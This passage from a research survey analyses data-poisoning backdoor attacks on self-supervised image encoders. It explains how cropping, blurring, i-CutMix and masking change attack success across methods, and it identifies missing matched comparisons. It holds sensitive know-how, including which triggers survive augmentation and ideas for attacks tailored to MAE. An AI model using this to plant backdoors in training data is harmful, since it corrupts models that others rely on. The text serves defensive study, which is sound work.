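They attribute the failure to cropping, and a rough calculation supports them. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. A square crop 20 pixels wide has 169 possible positions, and only one of them (0.6%) contains the whole corner patch. A crop of that size contains a randomly placed patch about 33% of the time. A researcher who tested only corner patches would conclude that all three methods are safe.

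Cropping therefore determines whether several of these attacks work, but it explains little of the difference in vulnerability between SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, which all crop in much the same way. It explains more of the difference between these methods and MAE, which never matches one crop with another, so an attack that depends on a pair of crops has no obvious way to work on it.

### Blurring

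CTRL's faint color pattern is hard to crop away but easy to blur. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, removing blur from pretraining raised the attack's success rate by 29 points for MoCo v2, about 55 for BYOL and SimSiam, and 59 for SimCLR. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only two to three points.

SimCLR was the most vulnerable and MoCo v2 the least, both with and without blurring, so blurring doesn't explain their order. It does change the size of the gap between them, which was 11 points with blurring and 41 without. If one team had trained SimCLR without blurring and another had trained MoCo v2 with it, the gap would have appeared to be 70 points. If the first team had used blurring and the second hadn't, MoCo v2 would have looked almost twice as vulnerable as SimCLR.

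Researchers who mean to compare pretraining methods can easily compare augmentation recipes by accident. Li and colleagues left blurring out when they introduced CTRL, and their 85.3% for SimCLR is close to the 81.1% that Chen and colleagues measured without it. Comparing that 85.3% with the 11.2% that Chen and colleagues measured for MoCo v2 with blurring would mostly show the difference between the two recipes.

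The trigger's definition gives an idea of how much of it a blur removes. Li and colleagues strengthen frequencies 15 and 31, and 31 is the finest pattern that a 32-pixel picture can hold. Chen and colleagues blur with a Gaussian filter whose width σ is between 0.1 and 2 pixels. For a pattern that varies in one direction, the fraction of its strength that remains at frequency *k* is roughly

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{\pi k}{32}\right)^2\right)$$

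Blurring with a σ of 1 pixel leaves about a third of the pattern at frequency 15 but only one or two percent at frequency 31. Enlarging a crop stretches the pattern, which partly protects it, so the real loss is often smaller.

Chen and colleagues find a large effect even though they blur only half of the views. If each view has an independent 50% chance of being blurred, a quarter of the pairs have no blur and preserve the trigger in both views, but half have one blurred view and one sharp view. In those mixed pairs, as in the one-view test by Saha and colleagues, the encoder can lower its loss by ignoring the trigger.

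Random noise weakened the CTRL attack much less than blurring did. When Li and colleagues added noise to the training images as a possible defense, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high at a noise strength of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 and fell to 16% at a strength of 25.

Other faint triggers have a similar weakness. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* tested the BadEncoder attack with three triggers that work well on supervised classifiers, including one that acts like a photo filter. These triggers worked poorly on self-supervised encoders. The features of triggered images resembled those of images that pretraining had altered in its usual way. An encoder that has learned to ignore color changes will tend to ignore a trigger that looks like one. BadEncoder tampers with the encoder directly, so these results are only indirect evidence about poisoned data.

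By the same argument, MAE could be more vulnerable to faint triggers than to patches. MAE's training doesn't blur images or change their colors, so a frequency pattern would reach the encoder with most of its strength intact, and reconstructing pixels doesn't train the encoder to ignore it. Zhuang, Xia and Li found that global triggers work better than local ones on MAE, which is consistent with this, though they didn't use CTRL's triggers.

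Large patches should survive a blur much better. Each colored cell in Saha and colleagues' trigger is about 12 pixels wide, so a blur of one or two pixels only softens its edges.

### Mixing

None of the standard recipes in the first table mixes pictures, but adding a mixing step called i-CutMix makes the patch attack far less effective. This step cuts a random piece out of one training picture and pastes it onto another. It also changes the loss so that the mixed picture counts partly as a match for each of its two sources, in proportion to the area each one fills.

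Tejankar and colleagues tried it as a defense on ImageNet-100 and averaged the results over ten targets.

| Method | Poison rate | ASR without mixing | ASR with mixing | Accuracy without mixing | Accuracy with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| BYOL | 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| MoCo v3 | 1% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

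Mixing reduced the number of false positives by a factor of 5.7 to 7.1 in every row. BYOL was still the most vulnerable of the three at the lower rate, which suggests that mixing weakens the attack about equally regardless of method. But BYOL with mixing had about half the ASR of MoCo v2 without it. Adding i-CutMix to either of these two methods would improve security more than switching from BYOL to MoCo v2, and would also improve accuracy.

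Mixing didn't remove the backdoor completely. BYOL still averaged 365 false positives, compared with 20 for a clean encoder trained with i-CutMix.

Tejankar and colleagues replaced the pasted pieces in i-CutMix with black boxes or random noise to find out which part of the method helps. They tested these variants on MoCo v3 with a single target, the Rottweiler, so small differences between the results mean little.

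| What pretraining pastes on the pictures | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on triggered images | FP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 42.9% | 1,412 | 28.5% |
| Pieces of other pictures (i-CutMix) | 75.6% | 70.5% | 268 | 5.4% |
| Pieces of other pictures, with the ordinary loss | 71.4% | 68.7% | 104 | 2.1% |
| Black boxes | 71.5% | 42.3% | 1,333 | 26.9% |
| Random noise | 70.5% | 46.7% | 1,480 | 29.9% |

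Covering part of the picture with black boxes or noise left the backdoor almost unchanged. Pasted pieces also cover part of the picture, but they protected against the backdoor even without the change to the loss. The protection therefore has to come from real image content being out of place.

Tejankar and colleagues think that i-CutMix forces the encoder to use the whole picture instead of relying on small regions. To test this on clean encoders, they cut influential patches out of ordinary training pictures, pasted them on test pictures and counted how many test pictures moved to the patch's group. For BYOL, the most influential patch from the wind chime pictures moved 690 test pictures without i-CutMix and 46 with it. Over all classes, i-CutMix reduced the total by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo v3.

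A second possible reason, which the same table can't rule out, is that mixing also spreads the trigger to other classes. ImageNet-100 has about 127,000 pictures, of which about 650 are poisoned. If every picture receives a piece of a randomly chosen one, about 650 of the pieces in each pass through the dataset also come from poisoned pictures. Some of those pieces contain the trigger, and nearly all of them land on pictures of something other than a Rottweiler, such as a goose or a laptop. This makes the trigger a less reliable sign of a Rottweiler, an effect that black boxes and noise wouldn't have. Pasting only pieces of clean pictures would separate the two explanations.

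### Masking

Masking can hide a single trigger, as Shen and colleagues suggest, but it hides the whole trigger in only about 1% of cases. Their 50 × 50 trigger is a little wider than three of MAE's patches, so it touches at least four columns and four rows of them. At about 88% of positions it touches exactly 16 patches, and otherwise it touches 20 or 25. MAE hides 147 of the 196 patches at random, so the probability that it hides all 16 is

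$$\prod_{i=0}^{15} \frac{147-i}{196-i} \approx 0.008$$

The opposite extreme, in which the encoder receives all 16 patches, is even rarer and happens less than once in ten billion times. On average, the encoder receives four patches.

Some of the 16 patches contain only a thin strip of the trigger, which might be too little to recognize. But in most positions, the trigger completely fills four patches, and masking leaves at least one of them visible to the encoder 69% of the time.

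These figures are for an uncropped picture, and cropping can remove the trigger far more often than masking does. If the trigger can be anywhere, a square crop that covers a quarter of the picture misses it completely about 36% of the time. MoCo v2 and BYOL use crops of that size too, and the attack still works on them. Hiding the trigger in some training steps is therefore a poor explanation for why MAE resists the attack and they don't.

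The black-box experiment also counts against the idea, because covering part of each picture barely protected MoCo v3. The comparison with MAE is loose, since pasting a box on a picture is very different from removing three-quarters of it in scattered squares, and MoCo v3 and MAE have different losses. But the result shows that an encoder can learn the trigger from partly covered pictures.

A single copy of the trigger already survives masking 99% of the time, so using nine copies can't help mainly by keeping some of the trigger visible. The extra copies do greatly increase how much of it the encoder receives. The share of visible patches that contain some of the trigger rises from about 8% with one copy to about 73% with nine copies that don't share any patches. A white square also failed with nine copies where some colored triggers succeeded, although masking hides every color equally often.

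Masking could still weaken the attack by breaking the trigger into pieces. The encoder usually receives about a quarter of the trigger, in a different combination of pieces each time, so it may never learn the complete pattern that appears in a test image.

Shen and colleagues tested masking directly, but in a different attack. They used BadEncoder to tamper with a finished MAE encoder, with and without masking during the attack. On STL10, the ASR was 99.2% without masking and 0% with it. This is weak evidence that masking protects MAE, because accuracy on ordinary images also fell from 94.6% to 47.0%. They explain that BadEncoder compares the outputs of the clean and altered encoders patch by patch, and random masking makes it compare patches that don't correspond. Masking therefore disrupted the attacker's training procedure, which a data-poisoning attack doesn't use.

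Researchers could test the effect of masking directly by pretraining MAE on the same poisoned pictures with 25%, 50% and 75% of each one hidden, and comparing the ASR with a clean baseline at each setting. If masking protects MAE by hiding the trigger, the attack should get steadily stronger as more of each picture is visible. The context autoencoder gives reason to doubt this, since it hides only half of each picture but had a lower ASR than MAE.

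## Which comparisons are fair, and which have never been made?

The fairest comparisons are all among SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. No matched comparison has turned up between any of these four and DINO or MAE. Comparing figures from different papers is risky, because four groups that ran the same attack on the same method got success rates from 5.5% to 50.9%.

### Four results for one attack

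All four groups used the plain patch against MoCo v2 on a ResNet-18. Each poisoned about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Study | ASR | Accuracy on ordinary images | Labels for the classifier | Epochs | Patch (pixels) | Target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.5% | 70.2% | 10% | 200 | 40 × 40 | 1 |
| Saha and colleagues | 9.3% | 50.1% | 1% | 200 | 50 × 50 | 10 |
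| Tejankar and colleagues | 14.2% | 50.0% | 1% | 200 | 50 × 50 | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | 50.9% | 67.9% | apparently 10% | 300 | 50 × 50 | not stated |

The results span 45 points. With the plain patch, the widest overall gap any of these groups found between two methods that match views was 36 points, between BYOL and SimCLR in Chen and colleagues' tests. Comparing MoCo v2's 50.9% from that study with BYOL's 42.0% from Tejankar and colleagues would suggest that MoCo v2 is more vulnerable, but both groups found that BYOL is.

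The share of labels used to train the classifier explains little of the range of results in the table. When Saha and colleagues used 10% of the labels instead of 1%, their figure rose only from 9.3% to 12.2%. The lowest and highest results probably both come from classifiers trained on 10% of the labels, and the encoders behind those two results were about equally accurate.

Longer training is also unlikely to explain the 50.9%. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 epochs instead of 200, and the extra 100 epochs would have had to more than triple the ASR, from 14.2% to 50.9%. In the training curves that other groups have published for BYOL and MoCo v3, false positives changed by less than half between epochs 100 and 200.

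Feature normalization may explain part of the increase from 9.3% to 14.2%. Before training the classifier, Tejankar and colleagues scaled each feature vector to length one, then standardized each feature to mean zero and variance one. Saha and colleagues describe no such step. Chen and colleagues also scaled their feature vectors to length one. But two of the ten targets, the Rottweiler and the American lobster, produced about two-thirds of the increase, and the counts for the laptop and the goose fell. A change in the classifier alone would probably have affected the targets more evenly, so chance in pretraining seems to have contributed.

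The source of the poisoned pictures could help explain the 5.5%. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on half of the target class's existing pictures. Zhang and colleagues took 650 pictures from the later task's dataset and added versions with the trigger to the pretraining data. If the clean originals stayed in the data, only a third of the target class carried the trigger.

Two other results suggest that clean pictures of the target class weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues measured ASRs between 8% and 18.3% for four target classes that were missing from the pretraining data. Tejankar and colleagues attacked BYOL by putting the trigger on all 700 training pictures of one dish from Food101, a dataset of food photographs, and adding them to ImageNet-100. The ASR averaged 63% over four dishes, compared with 42% in their usual test. The classes and the later tasks also changed, so neither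 result isolates the effect of the clean pictures.

The triggers also differed, as Zhang and colleagues used a smaller patch made of random pixels instead of large colored cells. But a larger patch doesn't always raise the attack success rate. For BYOL with the Rottweiler as target, Tejankar and colleagues got rates of 39% with a 50-pixel patch, 32% with a 75-pixel patch and 50% with a 100-pixel patch.

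They pasted the 50-pixel patch within the middle half of the picture but the larger ones anywhere, and this difference in placement may matter more than size. A square crop covering a quarter of the picture contains the whole 50-pixel patch about 30% of the time if the patch is in the middle half, but only 13% if it can be anywhere. Saha and colleagues say only that the position was random.

The choice of target can't easily explain the 50.9%, which is higher than MoCo v2's result for any of the ten targets in either of the two older studies (the maximum was 38%). It is also higher than the 34% that Saha and colleagues averaged when they poisoned the whole target class. Some combination of these differences may be responsible, or a difference that the papers don't describe.

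A single correction factor wouldn't make the studies comparable, because the change of recipe affected MoCo v2 and BYOL differently. Chen and colleagues' figure is 5.5 times that of Saha and colleagues for MoCo v2, but only 2.4 times for BYOL. As a result, BYOL's figure is three times MoCo v2's in Saha and colleagues' study, but 1.4 times in Chen and colleagues'.

### When the attack itself changes

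Two papers can also use one name for different attacks. Li and colleagues (2022) tested PoisonedEncoder on ImageNet-100 and found an ASR of 1.0% to 1.4%, about chance, on SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. They say the figure is low because the attack targets specific pictures and doesn't generalize to everything with a trigger. Zhang and colleagues reported 76.7% for PoisonedEncoder on MoCo v2, but they had changed the attack by giving it a patch trigger.

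CTRL's strength also varies between papers. Li and colleagues normally strengthened their chosen frequencies by 50 in poisoned pictures and by 100 in test pictures. Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 200 and got 28.8% on MoCo v2, compared with 1.1% in Chen and colleagues' test.

Papers can also misreport the results they cite. Li and colleagues say the plain patch succeeds at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100, but Saha and colleagues reported 9.3% for that dataset. The 2% figure matches Saha and colleagues' result on the full ImageNet.

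### How closely a repeat agrees

Results agree much better when two groups use the same procedure. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, repeated the plain patch attack on MoCo v3 with a ViT-B. They used the same ten classes as Tejankar and colleagues, triggers from the same set and 1% of the labels. Their average ASR was 38.8%, compared with 34.5% in the earlier study. With the whole target class poisoned, the averages were 50.4% and 51.2%.

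Results for individual classes agreed less well. Eight of the ten classes were within ten points of the earlier result at the lower poison rate, but the ASR for the Rottweiler class was 63.9% in one study and 28.5% in the other. A comparison based only on Rottweilers could have exaggerated or hidden a large difference between methods.

The per-class results also show how many targets a fair test needs. In Tejankar and colleagues' data, BYOL's lead over MoCo v2 averaged 28 percentage points across the ten targets, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. If other pairs of methods vary as much, the standard error of the average gap would be about 13 points with three targets and about 7 with ten. Even in a ten-target test, a gap smaller than roughly 15 points could easily be chance.

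### Training length and feature quality

Attack success can change greatly during training, so two encoders trained for the same number of epochs may not be at comparable stages. The table gives false positives at different points in training, with accuracy on ordinary images in parentheses. The BYOL figures come from Tejankar and colleagues and the MoCo v3 figures from Qian and colleagues.

| Epoch | BYOL, Rottweiler | BYOL, ambulance | MoCo v3, laptop | MoCo v3, goose |
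|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 (27.2%) | 68 (26.9%) | 114 (24.4%) | 115 (24.5%) |
| 40 | 392 (43.6%) | 66 (43.3%) | 416 (38.5%) | 181 (39.0%) |
| 60 | 3,145 (53.1%) | 285 (53.0%) | 2,390 (51.8%) | 566 (52.2%) |
| 100 | 2,690 (60.9%) | 1,042 (61.4%) | 2,238 (64.1%) | 1,223 (64.2%) |
| 160 | 1,420 (65.8%) | 705 (66.1%) | 2,492 (69.0%) | 1,420 (69.0%) |
| 200 | 1,927 (66.4%) | 896 (66.8%) | 2,593 (69.2%) | 1,758 (69.4%) |

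In all four cases the backdoor was weak at epoch 20, when the features were poor. After that, accuracy rose steadily, but the number of false positives didn't. BYOL's false positives for the Rottweiler more than halved between epochs 60 and 160 and then rose again. The count for the goose was still rising late in training.

These curves also allow a rough test of whether BYOL is more vulnerable than MoCo v2 only because its encoder is better. At epoch 60, BYOL was about 53% accurate, close to the 50% MoCo v2 reached at the end of training in the same study. At that point, BYOL had 3,145 false positives for the Rottweiler, compared with 1,094 for the fully trained MoCo v2 encoder, and 285 for the ambulance, compared with 103. Both BYOL counts were nearly three times as high, so its higher accuracy probably doesn't fully explain its greater vulnerability.

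The test covers only two targets, and its result depends on the point in training chosen. At epoch 40, BYOL had fewer false positives than the finished MoCo v2 encoder on both targets, but it was also less accurate. A better test would save encoders from both methods throughout training and compare them at several levels of accuracy.

We found no such curve for MAE. Saha and colleagues trained MAE for 800 epochs, while the study that pasted nine triggers on each picture trained it for 200. Without one, it isn't clear whether MAE's weak response to a single patch is stable or the backdoor was still growing when training stopped.

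### The classifier on top

Some tests freeze the encoder and others fine-tune it, and the effect of this choice on the attack success rate (ASR) varies too much to correct for. Li and colleagues found that, for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the whole network instead of freezing the encoder lowered the ASR from 67.3% to 65.1% when the CTRL trigger on the test images had a strength of 50, and from 86.3% to 71.7% when it had a strength of 100. Fine-tuning cut the ASR of the plain patch on MoCo v3 by more than half.

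Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so it's harder to dismiss MAE's low count as a product of fine-tuning. But SimCLR's small drop doesn't measure how much fine-tuning protected MAE, because the method, the trigger and the network all differ.

The frozen-encoder result is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report 36%, not 67.3%, for a trigger of strength 50 in another test in the same paper, apparently with the same settings. This difference is far larger than the effect of fine-tuning.

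Even when the encoder is frozen, the classifiers can differ. Li and colleagues put a two-layer network on top of it, while most other groups trained a linear probe. A two-layer classifier can use combinations of features that a linear one can't, so it may respond to a trigger differently.

In one comparison, how the classifiers were trained made little difference. Saha and colleagues trained the linear classifiers for BYOL and MoCo v2 differently, but BYOL kept its threefold lead over MoCo v2 when Tejankar and colleagues trained both the same way. The two methods' pretraining still differed in optimizer and batch size.

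### The network

Li and colleagues ran the CTRL attack against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and varied only the network. All the networks they compared were convolutional.

| Network | ASR (%) | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 38.3 | 76.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 54.8 | 74.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 85.3 | 80.5 |

The attack success rate (ASR) with ShuffleNet-V2 was less than half of that with ResNet-18, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that the attack is insensitive to the network. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V2 were almost equally accurate and their ASRs differed by more than 40 points.

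If the choice of convolutional network matters this much, switching to a transformer could matter too. No study found so far poisons one pretraining method on both a ResNet and a vision transformer with everything else fixed. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. each tested their own attacks on several networks. Both report that the attacks carry over, but they show the results only in charts.

Such a study could help explain why MoCo v3 on a ViT-B had a much higher ASR than MoCo v2 on a ResNet-18. Better features are unlikely to be the only reason, because MoCo v3 at epoch 60 was about as accurate as the finished MoCo v2 encoder but had 2,390 false positives with the laptop as target, compared with 466 for MoCo v2.

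### Which pairs have been tested

In the table below, "matched" means that at least one study compared the method with another in the table using the same data, poison, network and type of classifier. Settings that belong to the method, such as the learning rate, may differ. "Unmatched" means that a result exists, but the other conditions differed or the published details don't confirm that they were the same. "Not found" means that there is no result in the studies discussed so far, though newer benchmarks and code libraries may contain some of these tests.

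| Method | Plain patch | Repeated patches | Faint or whole-picture trigger | Object and trigger side by side | Noise without a trigger | Attacker without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Matched | Not found | Matched | Unmatched | Matched | Unmatched |
| MoCo v2 | Matched | Not found | Matched | Matched | Matched | Unmatched |
| MoCo v3 | Unmatched | Unmatched | Not found | Not found | Not found | Unmatched |
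| BYOL | Matched | Not found | Matched | Unmatched | Matched | Unmatched |
| SimSiam | Matched | Not found | Matched | Matched | Matched | Not found |
| SwAV | Not found | Not found | Not found | Unmatched | Not found | Not found |
| DINO | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Unmatched |
| DINOv2 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| MAE | Unmatched | Unmatched | Unmatched | Not found | Not found | Not found |
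| Other masked models | Unmatched | Unmatched | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

All the matched results are for four methods that train an encoder by matching two views. Someone choosing an encoder today would most want to see these methods compared with self-distillation and masked-image modeling, but there are no matched results for that comparison under any attack.

Two methods can both be marked as matched in a column without having been matched with each other. For the plain patch, Li and colleagues matched BYOL with SimCLR and SimSiam, while Chen and colleagues matched MoCo v2 with SimSiam. BYOL and MoCo v2 have been compared with each other three times on ImageNet-100, but each time the two were trained with different optimizers.

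*ASSET*, Pan and colleagues' study of poison detection, is a good place to look for missing results because it covers MAE, SimCLR, MoCo v3 and BYOL together.

### The comparisons that matter most

The most useful missing test would compare DINO with MAE on the same vision transformer. Researchers could pretrain both on the same poisoned ImageNet-100 images, with ten target classes, and train a clean encoder of each kind for comparison. They would need to evaluate each encoder both frozen and fine-tuned for the same number of epochs. They could also include MoCo v3 to check the setup. Two groups have measured its attack success rate on a ViT-B at 34.5% and 38.8%, so a much lower figure would suggest an error.

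Training the encoders would take a moderate amount of computing time. Tejankar and colleagues needed about 16 hours to train one MoCo v3 encoder on ImageNet-100, and Saha and colleagues needed 15 hours on eight GPUs to train one MAE encoder. If DINO takes about as long, training thirty poisoned encoders would take roughly three weeks on one eight-GPU machine.

A fair test of masked models also needs attacks designed for them. CorruptEncoder, Noisy Alignment and BLTO exploit the matching of two views, so a low ASR for MAE under these attacks might only mean that they don't suit it. PoisonedEncoder, for example, looked weak in Li and colleagues' test, which used a task it wasn't made for.

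Training BLTO's trigger generator with MAE as the surrogate encoder could produce an attack tailored to MAE. A simpler option is to repeat a small pattern across the image, so that even a few visible patches contain all of it. A fair comparison would then test each method against the strongest attack known against it, and also test each attack on the other methods.

A third gap concerns DINOv2, which combines self-distillation with the prediction of hidden patches. Training a small version with both losses, and then with each loss alone, would show whether the combination is as vulnerable to poisoning as the more vulnerable of the two losses. That test would be more relevant to current encoders than another comparison of SimCLR with BYOL.
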